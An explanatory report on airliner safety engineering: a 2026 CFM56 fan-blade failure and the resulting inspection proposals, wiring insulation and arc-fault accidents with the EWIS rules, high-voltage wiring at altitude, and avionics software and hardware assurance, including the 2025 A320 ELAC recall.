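One possible explanation is that this crack grew much faster than the inspection programme assumes. A fatigue crack leaves fine lines called striations as it grows. Here they were relatively coarse and evenly spaced. The NTSB considers this consistent with high-amplitude fatigue, which is caused by unusually large stresses that repeat more than once per flight.

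The vibration record makes rapid crack growth plausible. Near the end of the take-off roll, one sensor's reading jumped from about 0.2 to 1.7 on the pilots' display scale, then rose to 4.3 during the climb. The crew reduced power and the vibration fell, but when power increased again the reading reached the recording limit of 5. The bang came about nine minutes and twenty seconds after the start of the take-off roll. A fan turning at 5,000 revolutions per minute makes nearly 47,000 revolutions in that time, so a crack that grew to a depth of 16 millimetres would have grown by an average of about 0.0003 millimetres per revolution. This is only a rough check, since the NTSB has not said when the crack began or how often the damaging stress repeated.

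Investigators found bird remains in the engine and rounded dents on the leading edges of four other blades. The Air Current reports that they are examining whether a bird strike played a part. Crews had reported four suspected bird strikes on this engine in the previous year, and mechanics had found no damage after any of them. But there was heavy fretting, or wear from small rubbing movements, where the broken blade's dovetail pressed against its slot, and the rubber-like material on its spacer had deteriorated. A bird strike could explain the sudden vibration. The wear might point to an older problem at the blade's root, or the vibration might have caused it.

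The NTSB has not determined a cause. It reprimanded Ryanair's chief executive, Michael O'Leary, for telling investors that the inquiry was focusing on foreign object damage rather than the airplane's age or maintenance, and said it had ruled nothing out.

As in 2018, the fan blade did not break out sideways through the engine casings. The NTSB nevertheless titles its case page *Ryanair Uncontained Engine Failure followed by Cabin Depressurization and Passenger Window Injury* (2026). The consultancy Aerossurance's *'Uncontained' CFM56-7 FBO Failures* (2016) puts "uncontained" in quotation marks for the Southwest accidents. The dispute over the word reflects the gap between the two approvals, because the casing can satisfy the engine test while fragments still reach the cabin.

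The parts of the engine installation that the NTSB examined had none of the 2025 modifications, but it is too early to say that the modifications would have prevented the injury. Pieces of the cowl came off on Flight 1380, whereas the inlet and fan cowls stayed attached on the Malta Air airplane. Its inlet had two punctures ahead of the fan, each more than 30 centimetres long. Stronger fasteners help keep a damaged inlet in place, but they won't necessarily stop a blade fragment from going through its skin.

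In February, a fan blade had also failed in the left engine of an Arik Air 737-700 flying from Lagos with 87 people on board, and the crew diverted to Benin, according to *After Preliminary Investigation, NSIB Confirms Engine Blade Failure Cause of Arik Air* (Eze, 2026).

### The 2026 proposals

Three weeks after the Malta Air accident, EASA and the FAA proposed to change the inspections. EASA's *Notification of a Proposal to issue an Airworthiness Directive* (2026) explains that further information and design analysis had shown the need to inspect a larger area "to detect all potential cracks". Mechanics could therefore have followed the existing instructions and still missed a crack outside the area those instructions covered. The proposal keeps the limits of 17,000 and 1,600 cycles for most engines. Two models have much stricter limits, with a first inspection by 6,000 cycles and repeat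 inspections every 500.

The FAA proposal likewise adopts CFM's new procedures and larger inspection area. De Vries reports that it would cover 4,553 engines on US-registered airplanes and that each inspection would cost an estimated $340 per engine. A pair of replacement blades costs $208,385. Comments were due by 31 August, according to AviationPros (2026), and the changes will bind operators only if the agencies issue final directives.

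The FAA says it has received no factual information that connects its proposal to the accident, although the timing suggests a response. Travel Extra reports, citing people familiar with the work, that CFM was already preparing the new inspections for release in the third quarter of 2026. The FAA did give the accident as one reason for allowing 30 days for comments instead of 45.

Inspecting a larger area should catch more cracks that grow slowly. But if the Malta Air crack grew within a few flights, no practical inspection interval would reliably catch another like it, and safety would depend more on how crews respond to vibration and on the strength of the cowls. Jeff Guzzetti, a former NTSB and FAA investigator, told the Associated Press that the 2028 deadline had reflected the FAA's view of the risk and the time needed to get parts and do the work. He said the accident "may change things".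 The FAA declined to say whether it would bring the deadline forward.

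## Wire insulation: arcing, fire and the wiring rules

Mechanics can pass a probe over every fan blade in an engine, but they can't probe all of an airliner's wiring. The McDonnell Douglas MD-11 contained about 155 miles (250 kilometres) of wire, according to *Swissair 111*, an article by the American pilots' union ALPA. Much of an airliner's wire runs above ceilings and behind panels, and some wires have insulation less than a quarter of a millimetre thick.

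### Competing properties

The insulation normally has to last as long as the aircraft's structure. In that time the wire may vibrate against a bracket, run hot, or get wet with condensation, hydraulic fluid or de-icing fluid. Thicker insulation would help with most of this, but it adds weight. *Thermal analysis of wiring for weight reduction and improved safety* (van Benthem, de Grave and colleagues, 2011) estimates that a typical 150-seat airliner may carry over 1,500 kilograms of wiring. When Boeing chose a wire with thinner insulation for the 747 in 1969, it expected to save 400 to 600 pounds (about 180 to 270 kilograms) per airplane.

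Aircraft makers have relied mainly on three kinds of wire insulation in recent decades. Aromatic polyimide, often known by DuPont's trade name Kapton, is an amber film wrapped around the conductor. ETFE is a plastic related to Teflon, and manufacturers often cross-link it (bond its molecules together) so that it withstands heat better. Composite insulation has polyimide between layers of PTFE, the plastic sold as Teflon.

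The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Air transportation safety investigation report A98H0003*, on an MD-11 that caught fire in 1998, ranks four wire insulations from best (1) to worst (4). The ETFE it ranks is the ordinary kind, without cross-linking.

| Property | Polyimide | ETFE | Composite | PTFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low weight | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat resistance | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
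| Abrasion resistance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Resistance to cutting | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Chemical resistance | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Flammability | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Low smoke | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Flexibility | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Creep when hot | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Resistance to arc tracking | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Polyimide comes first in five properties and last in three, while the composite is never first or last. The ranks don't show how large the differences are, so a designer still needs test results for the particular wire.

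Douglas Aircraft changed its choice of wire insulation several times. In 1975 the FAA proposed a limit on smoke from wires, which polyimide could meet and cross-linked ETFE could not. After the FAA dropped the proposal, Douglas used the cheaper ETFE for general wiring and polyimide in the pressurised passenger section, mainly because polyimide gave off less smoke. In the early 1980s it found a problem with crimped joints on ETFE wires that had tin-coated conductors. Switching to nickel-coated conductors removed ETFE's price advantage, so Douglas adopted polyimide for all general wiring. It moved to the composite in 1995. The board lists smoke, joints and price as the reasons for the earlier choices, but not resistance to arc tracking, in which polyimide ranks last.

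### How an arc spreads

Arc tracking usually starts with minor damage and develops in stages:

1. Something exposes the conductor. The wire may chafe against a bracket, or its insulation may crack with age. FAA's *AC 43.13 Chapter 11 Electrical* (2001), a guide for mechanics, warns that machines for stamping identification codes have pierced thin insulation right through to the metal.
2. Moisture containing salt or dirt connects the exposed conductor to another one, or to the metal airframe. A tiny current leaks through the liquid.
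3. The current heats the liquid until parts of it dry out. Small arcs, at thousands of degrees, jump across the dry gaps.
4. The arcs char the insulation. Polyimide leaves a carbon residue that conducts electricity, whereas PTFE mostly turns to gas.
5. The carbon now carries current without any liquid. A much stronger arc forms and burns along the wire, charring the insulation of its neighbours until their conductors start arcing too.

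An arc can also start dry, if a metal edge cuts through the insulation of a live wire.

An ordinary aircraft circuit breaker may not stop any of this. It contains a metal strip that bends as current heats it, which protects the wire against a sustained overload. But an arc is intermittent, and its own resistance limits the current. Suppose an arc draws 60 amps for a tenth of the time. Heating depends on the square of the current, so the breaker's strip warms as if it were carrying a steady current of:

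60 × √0.1 ≈ 19 amps

A 15-amp breaker may carry 19 amps for minutes or longer while an arc destroys the wire bundle. If the breaker trips and someone resets it, power returns to a carbon path that can readily arc again. Engineers have since developed arc-fault breakers, which detect the irregular current of an arc but must not trip when a motor or lamp produces a similar pattern.

### Testing the wire

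For decades, the only test Part 25 required for wire insulation was a flame test. A technician holds a length of wire at 60 degrees to the horizontal and applies a Bunsen burner for 30 seconds. On average, no more than 3 inches (76 millimetres) of insulation may burn, the flames must go out within 30 seconds after the technician removes the burner, and burning drips must go out within 3 seconds. The wire carries no current during the test, so insulation that resists flame but is prone to arc tracking can pass.

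Industry standards cover arcing. SAE International's AS22759 series, which grew out of a US military specification, has a numbered sheet for each wire construction. Sheet 16, for example, covers wire with ETFE insulation over tin-coated copper, rated at 150°C and 600 volts. The test procedures are in a separate document, SAE's *AS4373 Test Methods for Insulated Electric Wire* (1995), last revised in March 2020. Most of the pass limits are in the specification for the wire.

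In the wet arc test, a technician cuts the insulation of two wires in a bundle of seven, connects the bundle to a power supply and drips salt water on the cuts until an arc forms. The technician later restores the power to see whether the damage spreads. In the dry test, a blade rubs through the insulation instead, much as a loose bracket would.

Lectromec's *High Voltage Arc Tracking Requirements (Part 1)* gives the usual pass criteria. The damage may extend no more than 2 inches and affect no more than three of the five wires the technician left intact. Only a very small number of these wires may have their insulation breached.

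The European wet test in EN3475 has a similar limit, about 5 centimetres, but Lectromec's *European Arc Track Resistance Testing* explains that the European test's bundle starts with bare conductors at one end and arcs more easily. Equal damage in the two tests therefore doesn't mean that the wires resist arcing equally well. Even a wire that passes may damage three of its neighbours, so the installer has to make sure none of them is the backup for the same function.

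### Installing the wire

The main installation standard is SAE International's *AS50881H Wiring Aerospace Vehicle* (2023). Under it, designers should run the wires of duplicate systems in separate bundles. Clamps should be no more than 24 inches (about 60 centimetres) apart, so that the bundle doesn't sag or rub. The radius of a bend must be at least ten times the diameter of the thickest wire in the bundle. The FAA's guidance on wiring adds that wires need enough slack to avoid tension, and that even wires inside ducts and conduits have worn through.

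The standard also limits current, because current heats the wire and heat ages the insulation. Designers start with the current that a single wire can carry in open air. They then reduce it, a step called derating, to account for heat from neighbouring wires and for thin air, which removes less heat.

The FAA works through an example with the derating curves. A bundle contains 35 copper wires rated at 200°C, in surroundings at 60°C and an altitude of 60,000 feet. Seven of the wires, or 20%, carry nearly their full current. The free-air curve allows 16.2 amps for the thinner wires, which are size 22. For a bundle of 35 wires with a fifth of them loaded, the bundle curve gives a factor of 0.52, and the altitude curve gives 0.79:

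16.2 × 0.52 = 8.4 amps

8.4 × 0.79 = 6.6 amps

A wire that could carry 16 amps on its own at sea level may carry less than 7 here. If all 35 wires were fully loaded, the bundle factor would be about 0.26, and the limit would fall to about 3.3 amps. The designer would have to use thicker wire, and wire doubles in weight with every three sizes up.

Van Benthem and colleagues argue that this method can make wiring heavier than necessary, because designers may assume the highest temperature, the thinnest air and the fullest load all at once. A wire may also run hotter than the designer expects, because the curves leave out poorly ventilated channels, composite structures and heat from neighbouring bundles. Lectromec's *Maximum Harness Ampacity* traces the data behind the curves to tests in the 1960s and reports that NASA has since found that a wire's position in a bundle noticeably affects heating.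 A computer model of the particular bundle can account for more of these factors, but the one van Benthem and colleagues built was accurate only to within 19°C for a wire at 150°C.

### TWA Flight 800

On 17 July 1996 a TWA Boeing 747 exploded off Long Island, New York, shortly after take-off, killing all 230 people on board. The NTSB established that fuel vapour in the tank between the wings had ignited. Air-conditioning equipment beneath the tank had warmed the fuel, which made the vapour flammable.

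The source of ignition is less certain. Wires ran into the tank to measure the fuel level. The NTSB thought the most likely cause was a short circuit outside the tank that put excess voltage on these wires, but it could not determine where in the tank the spark occurred or how. Silver-sulphide deposits on the measuring equipment may have contributed. The FAA's *Boeing 747-100* gives a slightly stronger account, in which the most likely scenario combines a latent fault inside the tank with a short circuit outside it.

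Boeing's rules on wire separation did not rule out such a short circuit. They required at least a quarter of an inch (6 millimetres) between protected circuits and other wiring in pressurised areas, and half an inch elsewhere. The protected circuits included the wiring to the fuel pumps but not the fuel gauge wiring. Douglas required 3 inches (76 millimetres) and did protect the gauge wiring. Federal regulations set no minimum distance. Boeing told investigators that its tests had shown that a quarter of an inch was enough to protect a neighbouring bundle, but the NTSB concluded that existing standards might not protect adequately against short circuits.

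The airplane's wiring was also in normal condition for its age, and TWA had followed accepted maintenance practice. This made the finding more worrying, since other old airliners were likely to have similar wiring.

More broadly, the NTSB called the policy of preventing explosions only by eliminating ignition sources "fundamentally flawed", because nobody could predict and remove every source. It also warned against relying only on failure analyses and fault trees to show that a fuel tank was safe. In 2008 the FAA began requiring measures to make the fuel vapour less flammable, which many airliners now do by filling the space above the fuel with nitrogen-enriched air.

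### Swissair Flight 111

On 2 September 1998 the pilots of a Swissair MD-11, flying from New York to Geneva, noticed an unusual smell in the cockpit. They attributed it to the air conditioning and later diverted to Halifax, Nova Scotia. About 13 minutes after the first smell, the aircraft's systems began to fail in quick succession. Seven minutes later it hit the sea, killing all 229 people on board.

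The Transportation Safety Board of Canada found that a fire had spread above the cockpit ceiling and most likely begun with an electrical arc. Investigators recovered 20 pieces of wire with melted copper. One came from a power cable for the in-flight entertainment system, which a contractor had installed about a year earlier under a supplemental type certificate. The arc on that cable was probably connected with the start of the fire, but the board could not tell whether another wire had arced first.

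Polyimide covered more than 95% of the original wiring in the area of the fire, but the entertainment cable had ETFE insulation, which ranks much better for resistance to arc tracking. The accident is therefore poor evidence that replacing polyimide would have been enough.

The board criticised the FAA for allowing a company to approve the entertainment system's installation without staff who knew enough about the MD-11's electrical system. However, it found no link between the fire and the way the installers had connected the entertainment system to the aircraft's power.

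The clearest finding was about the blankets that lined the fuselage to keep out noise and cold. Many were covered with metallised polyethylene terephthalate (MPET), a thin plastic film. The film was probably the first material to catch fire, and it provided most of the fuel. It had met the flammability standard in force, but a thin film can pass a burner test by shrinking away from the flame. Other cover materials on board also spread fire once alight. Silicone caps on the air-conditioning ducts then failed, and fresh air fed the fire. The certification rules had not required engineers to consider failures that a fire might cause.

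The board concluded that even if the pilots had headed for Halifax at the first smell, they could not have landed before conditions in the cockpit made a safe landing impossible. The materials therefore mattered more than the crew's decisions about when to descend or dump fuel. The FAA later ordered airlines to remove MPET-covered blankets, and in 2003 it introduced a tougher test that exposes insulation blankets to radiant heat as well as a flame. Limiting what a spark could ignite was the better defence, as it was with the fuel vapour on TWA 800.

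### The 2007 wiring rules

The accidents led investigators to examine wiring on other aircraft. The NTSB's inspections found cracked, damaged and contaminated insulation. Canadian investigators found faults on several other MD-11s that could have led to arcing. The industry had no requirement to record wiring faults as a separate category, so nobody could easily tell whether they were becoming more common.

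The FAA set up an advisory committee of airlines, manufacturers and regulators in 1998 to deal with ageing aircraft systems. As part of this work, engineers removed wiring from six retired airliners and examined it closely for damage that a mechanic looking at the outside of a bundle would miss. The committee recommended designing wiring with the same care as any other essential system. Until then, engineers had mostly treated a wire as part of the equipment it served, and a bundle serving ten systems had no safety assessment of its own.

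The FAA's *Enhanced Airworthiness Program for Airplane Systems/Fuel Tank Safety (EAPAS/FTS)* (2007) put this recommendation into law. The rule took effect on 10 December 2007 and gathered the wiring requirements into sections 25.1701 to 25.1733, the EWIS rules. The accompanying circular, the FAA's *Certification of Electrical Wiring Interconnection Systems on Transport Category Airplanes* (2007), explains what they require:

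- Section 25.1703 covers the choice of wire. A type that is prone to arc tracking, for example, should not go where it will flex and vibrate in damp conditions.
- Section 25.1707 requires enough separation to prevent a wiring failure from creating a hazard in other wiring or systems.
- Section 25.1709 requires a safety assessment of the wiring itself, with the same limits on catastrophic failure conditions as section 25.1309.
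- Section 25.1711 requires identification of wires, so that a mechanic can tell which ones need separation.
- Section 25.1729 requires maintenance instructions for the wiring.

The assessment covers both physical and functional failures, as Lectromec's *Physical and functional EWIS issues included in Rule 25.1709* points out. A broken wire to a seat-back screen has a trivial functional effect, but if that wire arcs and burns through two flight-control cables beside it, this common-cause failure could be catastrophic.

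In the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 25.1707 System separation*, the FAA requires "adequate physical separation" but still doesn't prescribe a distance, so an applicant has to justify the gap for the voltages and materials involved. Where a powerful cable runs beside a vital one, this is more demanding than a fixed distance, but it also depends more on the engineer's judgement.

The design rules generally don't require airlines to rewire older aircraft, so the FAA relied on maintenance for these. Aviation Today's *FAA Wiring, Fuel Tank Requirements Revised* (2007) reports that manufacturers of existing airliners with 30 or more passengers, or a maximum payload above 7,500 pounds, had to prepare wiring instructions for representative aircraft. Airlines then had to add these instructions to their maintenance programmes. The FAA's *AC 25-27* (2007) describes how to develop the instructions.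 Engineers go through the aircraft zone by zone and look for places where wiring runs near flammable material, including accumulated dust and lint, or near both the main and backup flight controls. They decide whether mechanics should clean the zone, inspect it generally or inspect particular wire bundles closely.

Cleaning may be the most dependable of these tasks, because it removes material that could catch fire even if nobody has found the damaged wire. A visual inspection can find a chafed wire on the outside of a bundle, but not one in the middle or inside a conduit.

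### High voltage at low pressure

Most airliners distribute power at 115 volts AC, and some newer ones at 230. Electric propulsion needs so much power that designers prefer much higher voltages, since doubling the voltage halves the current for the same power and allows thinner conductors. But high voltage can damage insulation in a way that is only a minor problem at 115 volts.

The damage comes from partial discharge, a tiny spark that crosses an air gap but not the whole distance between the conductors. The gap may be a bubble in the insulation or the space between two wires. Each spark erodes a little plastic, and after enough sparks the insulation may fail completely.

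Sparks form more easily in these gaps at altitude. Friedrich Paschen, a German physicist, showed in 1889 that the voltage needed for a spark depends on the air pressure multiplied by the width of the gap. A common approximation is:

V = Bpd ÷ [ln(Apd) − ln(ln(1 + 1/γ))]

Here p is the pressure in torr (760 at sea level), d is the gap in centimetres, A and B are constants for the gas, and γ is the average number of electrons that each arriving ion knocks out of the surface. For air, textbook values are about 15 for A, 365 for B and 0.01 for γ. With these values, a gap of 0.1 millimetres breaks down at about 870 volts at sea level, but at about 340 volts at 40,000 feet, where the pressure is about 141 torr.

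Air does not break down below roughly 330 volts, whatever the gap. A 115-volt AC supply stays under that minimum, peaking at about 163 volts to the airframe and 280 volts between phases. An 800-volt system exceeds it, although the solid insulation takes part of the voltage, which partly protects the gap. Designers can fill air gaps, use thicker insulation or put the equipment in a pressurised area, but all of these can add weight or make repairs harder.

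Higher voltage also makes arcs harder to stop. The current in a 400-hertz AC supply falls to zero 800 times a second, and an arc can go out each time. Many electric propulsion systems use direct current, which does not regularly fall to zero.

Standards for this wiring are incomplete. ASTM (2021) has a test for the voltages at which partial discharge begins and ends. But Lectromec says that the arc tests in AS4373 and EN3475 go no higher than 230 volts AC and that the industry has not agreed on what to use above that. Its president, Michael Traskos, who also chairs SAE's committee on wiring installation, notes that no research has yet validated applying results from one power system to another, such as from an 850-volt AC test to a 1,200-volt DC supply with rapid switching.

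SAE International (2021) took a first step by publishing one report that defines voltage levels and another on how high voltage affects wiring. SAE issues such information reports as guidance, not specifications. In 2026 the FAA was still handling much of the problem case by case, as in its special conditions for ZeroAvia's electric engine.

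## Avionics: assuring software and electronics

Software does not wear out, unlike wire insulation, which may be sound when an airplane leaves the factory and crack twenty years later. Any fault in software is a design error that was there from the start and is in every copy.

Software failures can still look random. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, explain that each flight supplies a different sequence of inputs, and a fault shows only when inputs that trigger it arrive. Software in a particular use therefore has a failure rate of a kind, but that rate is difficult to measure.

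### Three billion hours

Suppose a software failure would be catastrophic, so its rate must be below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, and the developer wants to show this by testing alone. If the true rate is λ, the chance of seeing no failure in T hours is e^(−λT). For 95% confidence, the test must be so long that software exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of running through it without a failure:

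T = −ln 0.05 ÷ 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3 × 10⁹ hours

That is about 342,000 years. A thousand test rigs running day and night would take 342 years, and any change to the software during that time would restart the count. For the 10⁻⁵ limit on major failure conditions, the same formula gives 300,000 hours, which a hundred rigs could finish in about four months. So testing can establish moderate reliability, but not the level a flight-control computer needs. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise calls the levels that anyone can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest".

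Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, examined two ways around the problem. One is to predict a program's reliability from how much it improves during debugging. In an experiment they cite, a program's chance of failing on any one input fell from 98% to less than 0.08% as programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would be reliable enough for a flight-control system once they had removed 23 bugs. But the later bugs would appear so rarely that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

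The other way is to have several teams write the same program separately and let the computers vote. If three versions each failed once in a million runs, independently, two would fail together about three times in a trillion. But programmers make similar mistakes in the same difficult places. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than if their failures had been independent. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that separate versions improve reliability, but find it very difficult to say by how much.

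The limit is less severe for systems that rarely have to act. A flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system handling one input a day would need about 16 months of testing instead of a million years, if testers could run it ten times a second. They doubt that many real systems receive inputs that rarely and can be tested that quickly. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, and that a developer who only follows a standard in such a case may miss chances to reduce risk.

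### From requirements to code

For most critical software, regulators instead accept evidence of how people developed and checked it. The main standard is RTCA's DO-178C (December 2011), which the FAA accepts as a means of compliance. It lists the objectives a developer must achieve and the records they must keep as proof, but doesn't prescribe a programming language or a way of organising the work.

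Ground spoilers are panels on top of the wing that rise after touchdown and press the airplane onto its wheels. Their software must extend them promptly on landing, and extending them in flight could be disastrous.

The developer starts with plans, which the FAA or its delegates review. Engineers then write high-level requirements, which set out what the software must do. For example, a requirement might say that when the pilot has armed the spoilers, the computer must extend them if both main landing gear legs are compressed or the main wheels are turning. In the design stage, engineers break each requirement down into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, such as which sensor to read, how often, and what speed counts as turning. Programmers then write the code. Reviewers check each stage's output against the previous stage's.

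Testers write tests from the requirements, because tests written from the code would only confirm that the program does what the programmer wrote. Some tests must use abnormal inputs, such as an impossible reading from a wheel-speed sensor.

The developer must also keep links, called traces, between requirements, code and tests in both directions. Going down, they reveal a requirement that nobody implemented or tested. Going up, they reveal code that no requirement calls for, such as a function left over from an earlier product. (A neural network, whose behaviour comes from training, has no lines of code that engineers could trace in this way.)

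Designers sometimes add requirements that do not trace to any higher-level requirement. They might decide to average the wheel speed over half a second because the sensor is noisy, but the averaging delays the spoilers. DO-178C therefore requires the developer to pass these "derived requirements" to the engineers responsible for the safety assessment.

The number of objectives depends on the software's development assurance level:

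| Level | Objectives | Objectives that need independent checking | Code coverage required |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 30 | Statement, decision and MC/DC |
| B | 69 | 18 | Statement and decision |
| C | 62 | 5 | Statement |
| D | 26 | 2 | None |
| E | 0 | 0 | None |

Independence means that someone other than the author, or a suitable tool, does the check. An author who has misread a requirement will probably misread it again during the review. At level C, a programmer may review their own code against the low-level requirements, but at levels A and B someone else must. Level A has only two more objectives than level B but twelve more that need independence, so much of the extra rigour comes from independent checking.

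### Four tests instead of eight

Tests based on requirements may not reach some of the code, so developers measure coverage, which is how much of the program's structure the tests exercised. If the tests missed a piece of code, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may have no purpose.

Statement coverage means the tests ran every statement at least once. Decision coverage means every decision, such as whether to extend the spoilers, came out true in at least one test and false in another. The strictest measure is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which also requires tests to show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome on its own.

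The spoiler decision has the form "A and (B or C)", where A means that the pilot has armed the spoilers, B that both legs are compressed, and C that the wheels are turning. Three conditions have eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | A: armed | B: legs compressed | C: wheels turning | Extend? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Yes |
| 2 | False | True | False | No |
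| 3 | True | False | False | No |
| 4 | True | False | True | Yes |

Only A differs between tests 1 and 2, and the result changes, so A affects the result on its own. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. Decision coverage would need only tests 1 and 2, and code that left out the wheels altogether would pass both. MC/DC also needs fewer tests than trying every combination, and the difference grows with the number of conditions. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations, and MC/DC can often cover it with 11 tests.

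Code can still be wrong when its tests achieve full coverage. Suppose the programmer mistakenly wrote "B or C, but not both". All four tests would still give the expected answers, and MC/DC would be complete, but the spoilers would stay down in an ordinary landing, when the legs are compressed and the wheels are turning. A tester working from the requirements would surely try an ordinary landing, and so would probably find the error. Developers should therefore use coverage to judge a set of tests, not to generate one. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly distinguish what a coverage test measures from the more useful claim that engineers infer from it, such as that the program has no unreachable code.

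Coverage doesn't help when the requirement is wrong. The example is a simplified version of the logic on the Airbus A320. In September 1993 a Lufthansa A320 landed at Warsaw in rain and a shifting wind. It touched down on one leg, and the wheels skimmed over the water without spinning up. For about nine seconds neither condition for extending the spoilers was true, so the computers kept them retracted, as their requirements specified. The airplane ran off the end of the runway and two people died.

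Coverage can also miss faults that take time to develop. In 2015 the FAA issued a directive for the Boeing 787 after Boeing found in the laboratory that the units controlling its generators would shut down after 248 days of continuous power because a software counter overflowed. (A 32-bit signed counter of hundredths of a second overflows after 248.6 days.) Every unit had the same counter, so units switched on together could all have shut down together and cut off the airplane's AC power. A line of code that adds one to a counter contains no decision to test under MC/DC, and running it once in a short test counts as covering it.

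### Custom chips and environmental tests

Designers now build many functions into custom chips instead of software. They describe the circuit in text that looks much like a program, and a tool converts the text into connections between logic gates. The finished chip can fail physically, but a mistake in the text is a design error that affects every chip made from that text.

RTCA's DO-254, from 2000, covers the development of these electronics. It classes a device as simple if tests and analysis can show that it works correctly, with no abnormal behaviour, in all foreseeable operating conditions. Few modern devices qualify. Even a circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible pairs of inputs, and testing a billion pairs per second would take nearly 600 years. Engineers can show by analysis that an adder works, but they can't do the same for a chip in which thousands of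 such elements interact.

For complex devices, DO-254 requires a process like the one for software, with requirements, design, verification and traces between them. Levels A and B need extra analysis. One option is to check that the tests exercised each element of the design, much like measuring code coverage in software. The method is hardest to apply to commercial processors, because their makers rarely disclose the full design. Applicants must rely more on the maker's published list of known faults, experience from other uses, and protection elsewhere in the system.

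DO-160G, another RTCA standard, sets out procedures for testing finished equipment against temperature, altitude, vibration, humidity, lightning, radio interference and other conditions. The severity of the tests depends on where the equipment will be installed, since conditions are milder in the cabin than on an engine.

Lightning usually passes through an airplane's skin without harming anyone inside, but the current induces voltages in the wiring, so engineers test whether the electronics can withstand them. In one test, they inject pulses directly into the pins of the equipment's connectors. For one standard pulse at level 3, the middle of five levels, the generator must be able to produce 300 volts with nothing connected, or 60 amps into a short circuit. At level 5, the figures are 1,600 volts and 320 amps. The pulse peaks after 6.4 microseconds and falls to half its peak after 69. Engineers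 apply ten pulses of each polarity and then check that the equipment still works. A separate test induces pulses in the cables while the equipment is running, because a pulse too weak to damage a circuit may still corrupt its data.

Radio interference can corrupt data too, so other tests expose running equipment to strong radio fields and check that its own emissions stay within limits. DO-160G has no test for cosmic radiation, so developers have to deal with it through analysis and design.

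### The A320 recall

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without any command from the pilots. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the movement within about five seconds. The airplane lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa, Florida.

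The A320 has two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which control pitch and roll. In its report to the FAA, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*, JetBlue named the second ELAC as the cause of the upset. Airbus concluded that a recent version of the ELAC, L104, might be at fault. According to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s*, Airbus said that intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the flight controls.

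On 28 November, 29 days after the event, Airbus told airlines to replace L104, and EASA and the FAA issued emergency directives the same day. EASA's order took effect on 29 November and required airlines to replace it before the next flight. They could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where mechanics could do the work.

The regulators moved quickly because an uncommanded elevator movement could exceed the strength of the airplane's structure and prevent safe flight and landing (FAA, *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes*, 2026). The FAA estimated that about 550 of the 2,007 US airplanes covered needed the change, at three hours' labour each.

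Airlines fixed the problem by going back to the previous software version, L103+. This took a few hours at most on newer airplanes, but some older ones needed different hardware, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue*. Soon fewer than 100 of about 6,000 airplanes still needed the modification, Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reports. Few physical defects can be repaired so quickly. Most of the fleet needed no new parts, and airlines already had experience with the earlier version.

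The suspected mechanism is a single-event upset, in which one high-energy particle changes a binary digit in a memory or processor. The number 5, for example, is 00000101 in eight binary digits. If a particle flips the second digit from the left, the computer reads 69.

*Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) describes the usual defences. Several channels can perform the same calculation and outvote one that goes wrong. Memory can store extra digits that let the hardware correct an error, although this doesn't protect data inside the processor. Software can add another layer of protection. Daniels, who helped write DO-178C, worked on the landing gear software for the Airbus A380, which kept three copies of all critical data, one of them with every digit reversed. If a particle corrupted one copy, the program could restore it from the other two.

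Daniels suspects that L104 introduced a function that the other channels did not cross-check, and that its software had too few defences of this kind. He presents this as a guess, because Airbus has released no further details. He notes that the FAA and EASA had published guidance on such upsets years earlier, and that a companion volume to DO-178C lists more than twenty defences. If he is right, the gap was most likely in the requirements. DO-178C's reviews and tests check that the code meets its requirements, so if L104 was never required to protect a particular value, its code could have passed them all.

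Official investigators have confirmed much less. In its preliminary report, reproduced in *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026), the NTSB wrote that Airbus had identified a "concern with ELAC software design" as a possible contributing factor. The report does not mention radiation. France's accident investigator, the BEA, wrote in its notice *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025* that preliminary data based on the US authorities' notification suggested the event probably happened while control was switching between ELACs.

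Passengers suing JetBlue and Airbus have used this to dispute the radiation account. They allege that JetBlue already knew of a recurring fault during switchovers, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. Nobody has proved that in court, and both explanations could be true, since a corrupted value could itself have triggered the switchover.

It is also unclear who wrote the function. Thales makes the ELAC but apparently told Reuters that the software involved was not its responsibility, according to a contributor to an engineers' mailing list (*Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*). EASA's *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July 2026, still describes the ELAC malfunction only as a possible contributing factor.

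### Does the process make software safer?

Critics say there is little evidence that DO-178C's activities reduce failures. The standard sets 71 objectives for software whose failure would be catastrophic and 62 for software whose failure would be major. The permitted probability of a catastrophic failure condition is 10,000 times lower than that of a major one, but nobody has measured how much the nine extra objectives and the additional independent checks improve safety.

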